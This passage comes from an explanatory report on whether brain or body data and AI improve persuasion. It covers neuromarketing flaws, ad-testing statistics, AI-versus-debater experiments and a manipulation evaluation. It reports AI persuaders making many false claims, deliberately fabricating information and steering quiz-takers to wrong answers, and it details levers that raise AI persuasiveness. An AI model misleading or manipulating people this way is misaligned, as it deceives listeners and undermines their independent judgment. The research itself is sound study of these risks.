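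To do this, the network only had to recognise which commercial was playing. Gaze data could identify the commercial, because how often people look at a brand depends on how often the commercial shows it. This is the same kind of data leakage as when a model learns what brain activity looks like during a popular product's commercial. The 82.9% therefore doesn't indicate how well the network would judge a ninth commercial.

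#### The 97% accurate hit detector

Leakage also explains the most publicised result with these signals. Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, played 24 songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs, which had been out for up to six months. Thirteen were hits, with more than 700,000 streams, and 11 were flops. Software from Immersion Neuroscience, which Zak co-founded, converted heart rate into a score called "immersion", which supposedly combines attention and emotion.

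Immersion averaged 4.17 for hits and 4.10 for flops. People who did not already know a song liked hits and flops about equally (4.49 and 4.48 out of ten). A simple model used immersion and a score called "retreat", which adds up a song's least immersive moments. It correctly labelled 69% of hits and 62% of flops, equivalent to about 16 of the 24 songs. Labelling the songs by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 13. The comparison also favours the model, because the researchers had fitted it to these songs or to artificial data based on them.

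Merritt and colleagues considered 24 songs too few for machine learning, so they used software to generate 10,000 artificial records with the same averages and correlations as the real data. They trained a more complex model on half of these records, and it classified 97% of the other half correctly. Almost all the model's weight went to k-nearest neighbours, which here found the three training records most similar to each new one and gave it the label that most of them had.

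To see why this fails, suppose someone labels 24 songs "hit" or "flop" by coin toss, makes 400 slightly altered copies of each song's scores, and randomly splits all the copies evenly between the training data and the test data. Each test record then has about 200 near-copies with the same label in the training data. The method will match the record to these and predict its label correctly almost every time, even though the labels are random. Its predictions for a 25th song would be no better than chance, because the training data contains no near-copies of that song.

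Researchers at Princeton University identified this error and reanalysed the data correctly, setting some real songs aside first and generating artificial records only from the rest. Accuracy was then "little better than random". They also found that a model could reach 100% accuracy on the original artificial data, which suggests that the training half contained enough information to reconstruct the 24 songs.

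The original paper includes two checks, but neither answers this criticism, because the artificial records came from the same 24 real songs and so neither check used new data. The model labelled 23 of the 24 songs correctly, and it was consistently accurate when the researchers repeatedly divided the artificial data in different ways. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no other songs to test and that the model might have overfitted. They also report that a model using only the first minute of each song identified 82% of hits, but on the real songs it was right only 66% of the time overall.

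Zak told PsyPost that the streaming service had supplied only 24 songs and that the sample was young, but that the high accuracy gave reason to expect the result to replicate. However, the leakage would produce high accuracy even if heart rate had nothing to do with hits. According to Scientific American's *Can Your Body's Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*, Zak had not responded to questions about criticisms of the study by the time of publication. The neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch told the magazine that the immersion score needs more validation. The paper does not explain how the company's software calculates the score.

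Many other fields have this problem too. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* collects reviews that found leakage and related errors, including one medical review that found them in 27 of 65 papers and a review of research on law that found them in 156 of 171. The problem is especially severe when a dataset looks large enough for machine learning because it has thousands of readings, but the readings come from only a few songs or commercials.

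### Eight vendors and the same eight commercials

Companies that buy these measurements usually can't check for such errors because vendors keep their formulas secret. In 2010, the Advertising Research Foundation ran Neuro 1, the first of its two vendor comparisons. It gave eight vendors the same eight commercials for products including credit cards, cars and toothpaste. The vendors' methods included facial electrodes, facial coding, belts that record heart rate and breathing, EEG and fMRI. Independent academics then reviewed the vendors' reports.

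Stipp and Woodard, who wrote up this trial for the foundation, fault vendors for usually testing fewer than 100 people, and sometimes as few as 20, and fault some reports in the field for ignoring whether their findings were statistically significant. Vendors argued that small samples were enough because people's brains react more similarly than one might expect and because they took many measurements. The reviewers rejected both arguments. A thousand readings from each of 20 people give a more precise picture of those 20, but those people may still differ from the public.

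The verdict of "no common truth" comes from *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness?* (Varan and colleagues, 2015), written by five academics who had worked on the trial. The Advertising Research Foundation notes that the vendors' secrecy made it impossible to work out why their results differed. It also notes that some of the paper's authors owned neuromarketing companies, so they had a commercial interest in how buyers judge the field.

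The vendors' disagreement doesn't prove that their measures were worthless. Some of it may have arisen because they tested different people in different places, and a vendor measuring excitement need not agree with one measuring pleasure. Chance could also have contributed, since there were only eight commercials. If two vendors used the same instrument on separate panels, and their scores would correlate at 0.5 over a very large number of commercials, the correlation over eight could easily fall anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.9.

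Varan and colleagues recommended that vendors let others test their measures independently, according to WARC, an advertising trade publisher. They wanted vendors to compete on the quality of their data, as opinion pollsters do, rather than on having a unique measure. The foundation agreed that the field needed more transparency and validation, and drew up a list of questions for buyers to ask about samples, definitions and significance tests. Yet Stipp and Woodard also called it "competitive folly" for advertisers to put off learning about these methods. They encouraged advertisers to use the methods early in the creative process, even without tests of statistical significance, to spot problems in a story or message. That is reasonable if someone then checks the suggestions, but it uses the instruments to generate ideas rather than to predict sales.

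The foundation gave researchers at Temple $286,000 for the six-method study, its more open follow-up, according to The Brainfluence Podcast. Vinod Venkatraman, who worked on both that study and the later one with Ipsos, told the Fox School of Business that the main constraint is the number of advertisements, and that future studies should use hundreds. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 advertisements, and a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194. Few laboratories can show that many commercials to people wearing electrodes, but a company that records viewers through their own cameras and watches could do it fairly cheaply.

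## How much extra persuasion does a better forecast buy?

A forecast changes what people do only if a persuader uses it to send a different message. The simplest way is to write several messages, forecast how well each would work and send the one with the highest forecast. The benefit depends on how accurate the forecasts are, how many messages there are and how much their actual effects differ.

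### Choosing the best of ten

A message's true effect is the change it would cause if the whole audience saw it. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects across a set of messages, and r the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects. A message whose forecast is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a true effect r × s above average. If the highest of n forecasts is typically m standard deviations above average, the persuader's gain over picking a message at random is

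expected gain = r × s × m.

If the forecasts follow a bell curve, m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Suppose a campaign has ten appeals for a candidate, and s is one percentage point of support. A forecast with r = 0.30 would gain 0.30 × 1 × 1.54 = 0.46 points. A perfect forecast would gain 1.54 points, which is the limit if the campaign only chooses from these ten. To gain more, it would have to write better appeals.

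The formula assumes that everyone receives the same message and that the messages are separate attempts (ten rewordings of one appeal would differ less). It also assumes that r is the forecast's correlation with influence. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because neuroforecasting studies mostly correlate brain activity with sales, clicks or sharing, and the correlation with what the advertisement itself changed could be lower.

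If the persuader is wrong about which direction the signal points, r is negative and the forecast does worse than picking at random. An advertiser could easily have made this mistake with the anti-smoking banners in *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*.

### What a brain signal adds

If two forecasts have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the true effect and are uncorrelated with each other, their best combination has a correlation of √(r₁² + r₂²) with the true effect. The table applies this to ten messages, with s set to one percentage point. The weak brain signal has r = 0.11, the approximate correlation in the pooled analysis of 16 datasets. The film figures come from the experiment in which Genevsky and colleagues forecast the preferences of 2,956 internet users.

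| Existing forecast | Brain data added | r, before and after | Gain in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Weak signal | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.46 → 0.49 |
| Volunteers' choices of films | Their brain activity, as published | 0.31 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.86 |
| Volunteers' choices of films | Their brain activity, using adjusted R-squared | 0.27 → 0.50 | 0.41 → 0.76 |
| Live testing | Weak signal | 0.80 → 0.81 | 1.23 → 1.24 |

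Adding the weak signal to the survey increases the gain by only 0.03 points. This may be an underestimate, because the pooled analysis did not first average responses across a panel of volunteers. In a preregistered study of news articles by Chan and colleagues, which did average them, adding brain data to readers' ratings raised R-squared from 9% to 16%. According to the formula, that improvement would raise the gain from 0.46 to 0.62 points.

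The film projects give the most favourable result, even after correction. A stricter correction, which also allows for error in the model's three weights, lowers the 0.76 only to about 0.70. But the brain data was improving on a weak forecast, based on the choices of 32 volunteers who did not closely resemble the market. For the quarter of internet users most like the volunteers, adjusted R-squared implies a rise from 0.64 to 0.84 points. The extra gain is 0.20 points instead of 0.35, because the volunteers' choices alone already predicted this group better.

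Live testing means showing each message to a random sample of the audience and measuring what changes. It leaves the least room for improvement. Correlations combine as squares, so adding a correlation of 0.11 raises the squared correlation from 0.64 to 0.652.

Even the increase from 1.23 to 1.24 is too high, because the calculation assumes that the brain signal and the live test are uncorrelated. A live test measures the effect itself, with some random error, so any signal that predicts the effect must also correlate with the test result. Allowing for that correlation, the weak signal adds less than 0.002 points. A brain signal of r = 0.5, which would be an excellent result for this field, would raise the gain from 1.23 to only 1.27.

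Writing more messages would help a persuader more than the weak signal does. With the survey alone, increasing the number of messages from ten to a hundred raises the gain from 0.46 to 0.75 points. An AI can easily write a hundred appeals, but scanning people's reactions to them is slow. Each film project took about 16 seconds of scanner time per volunteer, so a thousand messages of that length would take almost four and a half hours per person. Software that predicts brain activity might remove this limit, although *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) found that one such program could not predict which moments of a video people rewatch.

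### How much real messages differ

All of these gains are proportional to s, and one percentage point is high for political advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The archive covers 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 people. In each experiment, people were randomly assigned to watch either one of the campaign's advertisements or an unrelated public service video, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The campaigns all supported Democrats, but they could not hide experiments that had gone badly, because the researchers had access to the whole archive.

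Some advertisements will look better than others by chance, so the researchers estimated how much of the variation remained after removing sampling error. The table gives their results for voting intentions, in percentage points.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects (s) | Spread within one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
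| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The last column is the most relevant because a campaign chooses among its own advertisements for its own race. With its values, adding the weak brain signal to a survey would gain about 0.04 points in 2018 and 0.01 in the presidential race. A perfect forecast of ten presidential advertisements would gain about half a point. The estimates are imprecise. For the other 2020 races, the confidence interval for the spread within an experiment runs from 0 to 0.78.

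People answered these survey questions right after watching. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the effects in the surveys were about 100 times the effects on actual votes in the field. If differences between advertisements shrink by the same factor, which Hewitt and colleagues assume but could not test, a gain of 0.03 points in a survey becomes roughly three votes per million viewers.

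The effects of other kinds of message may vary more. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design in which effects had a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units, compared with about 0.03 for the 2018 advertisements. Professionals had already polished the political advertisements, and most viewers knew something about the candidates, especially in the presidential race. An AI that wrote a wider range of messages on less familiar subjects would gain more from choosing well among them.

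Small differences between advertisements can still be worth money. The spread was about half the average effect (0.51), so advertisements are commonly 50% better or worse than average. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a campaign with $5 million to spend, assuming that untested advertising costs $200 per vote. The campaign would win about 25,000 votes without testing, and about 15,000 more if it spent part of the same budget on making and testing several advertisements. The simulation assumes that differences measured in surveys carry over to elections. Four of the co-authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

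On the same assumptions, adding the weak brain signal to a survey of ten advertisements would win about 380 extra votes, worth around $77,000, which is more than a scanning study costs. So brain data could be a sensible purchase for a very large advertiser even though it would make almost no difference to how persuasive its messages are. For a campaign with $1 million, the extra votes would be worth only about $15,000, less than the scans would cost.

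Features that predicted an advertisement's success in one set of elections usually failed to do so in another, so a campaign would struggle to use them in place of scanning or testing. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. Together, the main features accounted for 32% of the variation in effects on voting intentions in 2018 and 39% in the smaller 2020 races, but none of it in the 2020 presidential race (adjusted R-squared, as corrected in the errata). Out of 39 comparisons, the only consistent result was that pushier advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, though not their intention to vote for that candidate.

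The same could be true of brain signals, since a model trained on scans of one year's advertisements might have learned what worked in that year. Campaigns can avoid this problem by running live tests shortly before they use the results, which seem to hold for a while. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again.

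### More scans or more test subjects

Live testing needs large samples to reach the r = 0.80 in the table. For a yes-or-no outcome on which people are evenly split, it takes about 4,400 people per message when s is one point, and about 41,000 when s is 0.33, as in the presidential race. A large platform can easily test that many people. The presidential campaigns in the archive tested each advertisement on an average of 717 people, which gives an r of only about 0.17 by the same calculation.

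Even a campaign would gain more from a larger test than from spending the same money to add the weak brain signal. With ten advertisements and 717 people for each, choosing by the test alone would gain about 0.09 points, and adding the brain signal would raise this to 0.10. A scanning study costs roughly $30,000. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per person, so the same money would pay for another 1,200 people per advertisement and raise the gain from the test alone to 0.14. To match that, the brain signal would need a correlation of about 0.22 with the advertisements' true effects.

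Some individual studies report correlations above 0.22, so scanning could do better than live testing. But the calculation understates how well live testing works, because it ignores what researchers already know about each person. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted their 2020 results for party, ideology and other traits, which removes much of the noise in voting intentions. If the adjustment cut the noise by half, the brain signal would need a correlation of about 0.42 to match live testing.

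Campaigns increasingly use live testing. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of the 30 closest House races before the 2018 election and 20 of the 36 closest before the 2022 election. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that in 2025 the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it suggests that a brain-based method would have to compete with experiments as well as questionnaires.

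### Tests of messages chosen with brain data

These calculations all assume that correlations found in old messages carry over to new choices. A direct test would have two teams choose from the same messages, one using surveys or live tests and the other using those plus brain data. A large audience would then be randomly assigned to see one team's choice or the other's. No such experiment appears to have been published. Vendors offer case studies in which a client used brain data and some result later improved.

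The best-known case involves the cover of New Scientist magazine. NeuroFocus, the brain-wave firm that Nielsen later bought, recorded EEG from 19 readers looking at three possible covers, and the magazine printed the one that scored best. According to Research Live's *New Scientist hails neuromarketing test 'a success'*, newsstand sales were 12% higher than a year earlier, and the issue was the second-best seller of the year, in a usually slow month. NeuroFocus's chief executive, A. K. Pradeep, called the result "clear, unmistakable and very public validation". The magazine's deputy editor, Graham Lawton, was pleased with the sales but said it would be unscientific to conclude from them that neuromarketing works.

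Lawton was right, because the magazine never sold the other two covers. The New York Times and other outlets also publicised the experiment on the day the issue went on sale, and the issue's articles may have been more interesting than the previous year's. The selection formula gives another reason for doubt. With three covers, m is 0.85, so even a perfect forecast could raise sales by 12% only if the standard deviation of sales across covers was 14%. With r = 0.30, the standard deviation would have to be 47%, which is a lot for three covers of the same issue.

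Nielsen's own example, described in *The Brains Behind Better Ads* (Smith, 2014), used brain data to edit a television advertisement for the Shelter Pet Project, which encourages people to adopt animals from shelters. EEG and eye tracking showed that viewers' attention and emotion fell whenever the dog, Jules, was off screen, and that the ending split their attention between Jules, the logo and the web address. The makers cut down the scenes without Jules and simplified the ending. In the three months after the launch, average monthly visits to the website rose from 74,000 to 174,000.

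Smith, who worked for Nielsen's neuroscience division, reports no comparison group of regions randomly assigned to see the old version, so the increase could have come from the launch itself, especially if it brought more airtime. The new version also held viewers' attention better when Nielsen tested it again, but the makers had edited it to do well on those measures. Even without brain data, an experienced editor might have suggested showing more of the dog.

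Genevsky and colleagues suggest that their findings could identify "levers for intervention". They give the example of appeals for small loans, where a happy face can raise activity in the nucleus accumbens and also makes people more likely to lend. But even if a well-run experiment discovered a rule such as using happy faces, anyone could then follow it without a scanner. Brain research would deserve some credit for the discovery, but the rule would give no lasting advantage to a persuader who can measure brains.

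Academic experiments have come closer to a proper test. *A Neuro-Influence Experiment to Evaluate the Persuasiveness of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Promotion Messages* describes a trial of messages about medication that prevents HIV infection. It randomly assigns 60 people to see four messages from either an open contest or a conventional campaign, measures activity in the medial prefrontal cortex by shining light through the skull, and checks for changes in behaviour 30 days later. The trial can show whether the contest produced better messages, but not whether choosing messages by brain activity would help, because brain activity is one of the outcomes and wasn't used to choose the messages.

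Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain-based Prediction of Message Effectiveness (BB-PRIME)* describes a project that records readers' brain activity while varying how relevant health news seems to them personally and socially. This could show whether relevance causes people to share news or change their behaviour, but it would not show whether a writer with brain data does better than one who tries to make the news relevant without it.

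*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* is the largest pooled analysis in the field. Scholz, Chan and Falk, who worked on it, treat the question as unanswered. They told Dolan that a major goal is to run experiments with messages designed to activate the brain's reward and social systems, "to see if they become more effective". Chan said in the university's announcement, on the Annenberg School for Communication site, that such designs "may lead to" better messages.

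Nobody has an answer, perhaps partly because the expected differences are so small. An experiment would need about 44 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome. To detect the 0.35-point improvement that the corrected film results imply, it would need about 320,000 in each group, which a large online platform could provide.

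## How persuasive is AI without data from the body or brain?

An AI can write new messages during a conversation and answer each objection as it comes up, whereas an advertiser has to choose among finished messages. Body or brain data would add to what an AI can already do with text, so the baseline is how persuasive it is with text alone.

Meta-analyses of older AI systems found them about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI changed intentions less. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 people and found that large language models and people differed in persuasiveness by only 0.02 standard deviations.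 But their search ended in May 2025, seven of their 12 comparisons used a single fixed message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models.

### AI against skilled persuaders

Newer experiments reached a different result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people who had good reason to try hard. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

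The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

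| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

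The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The restricted AI still had 6.4 exchanges per conversation, compared with the debaters' 4.7, so each of its messages was probably no more persuasive than one of theirs.

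This still counts as superhuman persuasion in typed conversation, because the expert debaters had the same audience, topics and knowledge of the listener as the AI. But the AI's advantage comes from speed, and there is no sign that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did.

The experiment also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage they might not have elsewhere. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. They were strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. The results also do not show that AI would beat a canvasser face to face.

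#### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The researchers did not test a slowed AI here, so it is unclear whether speed also explains the AI's lead in this experiment.

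#### How long the effects last

Most of the AI's effect on opinions had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. It had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

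#### Questions with a right answer

An earlier experiment suggests that people can learn to resist an AI they deal with repeatedly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a human or AI persuader who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders, who were ordinary members of the public, earned money for persuading them.

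Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, and those Claude tried to mislead got 55%. DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform human persuaders overall, but it did when arguing for wrong answers.

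Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans' effectiveness didn't change. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The influence of a persuader that people meet every day would therefore depend partly on its reputation, an effect that experiments with a single conversation can't measure.

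### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. It covers 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the listener. They measured opinions before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average gain from each change, with baselines from a later version of the paper.

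| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Software that picks the best reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Software that picks the best reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |

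The gain from computing power was estimated by fitting a line across all the models. Among commercial models, which companies train further in undisclosed ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. So the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, seem to matter more than size.

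#### Choosing replies with a forecast

The researchers tested message selection directly. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers used random assignment to test whether this worked better than sending an ordinary reply. This kind of test is still missing for brain data.

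The results fit the selection formula, in which the gain depends on how much the messages differ. The software helped open models much more than commercial ones, and the researchers suggest this is because commercial models write more consistent replies, leaving less to choose from. Any forecast based on a listener's body or brain would also help less when the replies are similar. It would also have to improve on a forecast that already uses tens of thousands of conversations with known results.

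#### Facts, true and false

Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. Two approaches that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences with sympathetic questions, did worse than just telling the AI to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

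When the AIs made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

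The falsehoods probably didn't help persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Listeners are poor at noticing errors, though. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, people were barely more likely to feel the persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

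#### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Opinions about well-known politicians move much less than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 election, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

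When Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points. Most people had presumably heard fewer arguments about psychedelics than about Trump. Similarly, the campaign advertisements that Swayable tested had smaller effects in the presidential race than in less prominent races.

### Does knowing more about the listener help?

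Personalisation, which means adapting a message to information about the listener, is the closest existing test of what body or brain data might add. In the study of 707 issues, it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%, and no method added more than one point. The gains were small even though the AI had, depending on the method, people's starting opinions, their own explanations of those opinions, and nine facts such as their age, gender and party.

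Doubling the number of claims appears to add several times as much persuasion as personalisation does. The AI that competed with the debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and it was 4.2 points more persuasive at full speed. If each doubling has the same effect, that is about 2.6 points per doubling. Part of the 4.2 may come from other effects of longer and faster replies, but even if only half came from the number of claims, a doubling would add about three times as much as personalisation.

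The best-known evidence for personalisation is weaker than it first seemed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had this information than with a person who didn't. When GPT-4 didn't have the information either, the odds were 22% higher than with a person, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human opponents did no better when they had the information.

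The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The correct estimate is 49% higher odds with personal information, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = 0.07).

This interval includes the much smaller effect in the larger study. If opinions on the 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3% higher odds. The two studies are therefore consistent, and the larger one gives a far more precise estimate, though for a different kind of conversation.

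#### Why the findings conflict

One reason is that researchers compare personalised messages with different alternatives. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when these matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. But it compared messages written for liberals with messages written for conservatives. Suppose a general message moves people by 6 points, a matching one by 6.5 and a mismatched one by 4. The matching message beats the mismatched one by 2.5 points, but a campaign that already has the general message would gain only 0.5 by personalising.

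Studies that compare personalised messages with a general message tend to find little benefit from personalisation. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but no more so when it adapted them to the reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a general one. One explanation is that the strongest argument for a policy is the same for nearly everyone. If so, a persuader has no reason to send different people different messages, however much it knows about them.

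The kind of information could matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies give the AI only people's opinions or demographic details, and cites an argument that personality traits and moral values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts, who ran the GPT-4 experiment, agreed that their result did not show that personalisation is ineffective and said they expected later studies to find benefits. The later study of 707 issues did find a benefit, but it was small even though the AI could read people's reasons for their views. An explanation of why someone opposes a policy seems more useful to a persuader than a personality score, so data on personality or moral values may not change the result much.

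The comparison is also imperfect because an AI without a profile can learn about people from what they write during a conversation. If someone objects to a tax because of its effect on farmers, the AI can talk about farmers in its next reply. GPT-4.5's 3.6-point advantage in conversation over a fixed message therefore includes some benefit from learning about the listener. It also includes the benefit of saying more, so learning probably accounts for less than the full 3.6 points. Signals from a listener's body would have to improve on what the AI can already infer from the listener's replies.

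Personal details seemed to help more in the debates, perhaps because the AI's messages were shorter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the choice of argument mattered. An AI that makes 37 claims can include many arguments without information about which one will appeal to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one reason the number of claims predicts persuasion. If so, knowing more about the listener would help most with short messages, such as advertisements, notifications or spoken remarks. An experiment could test this by varying both the length of the messages and what the AI knows about the listener.

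Finally, a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which tests an AI that adapts to hidden bodily signals, therefore measures whether a message seems persuasive separately from whether it changes minds. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

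### Opinions and actions

Most estimates of the effect of personalisation concern opinions, and what changes opinions may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models talked to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

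The AI versions that most increased support for a petition did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18. These figures are imprecise because they are based on so few data points. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

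Of the strategies tested, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing their opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did, and who therefore had less need of more information.

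The most successful strategy let the AI switch between all the other techniques during the conversation. It raised the share who signed by 23.7 percentage points, 2.5 more than the best single technique. Some of that extra 2.5 points may come from combining techniques instead of picking the right one for each person, so it is a generous estimate of what the AI gained by adapting to the listener.

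For opinions, the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage, and personal information adds little. For behaviour, nobody has shown what explains the advantage, so knowledge of the listener could matter more. But all eight strategies worked fairly well, and the researchers conclude that getting people to talk to the AI at all may be harder than finding the right technique. The participants in these experiments were paid to talk to an AI, whereas most people can end the conversation.

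### What a developer's own evaluation found

Companies that build AI models have begun to test them for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens people's reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Ordinary persuasion gives people evidence and lets them judge it.

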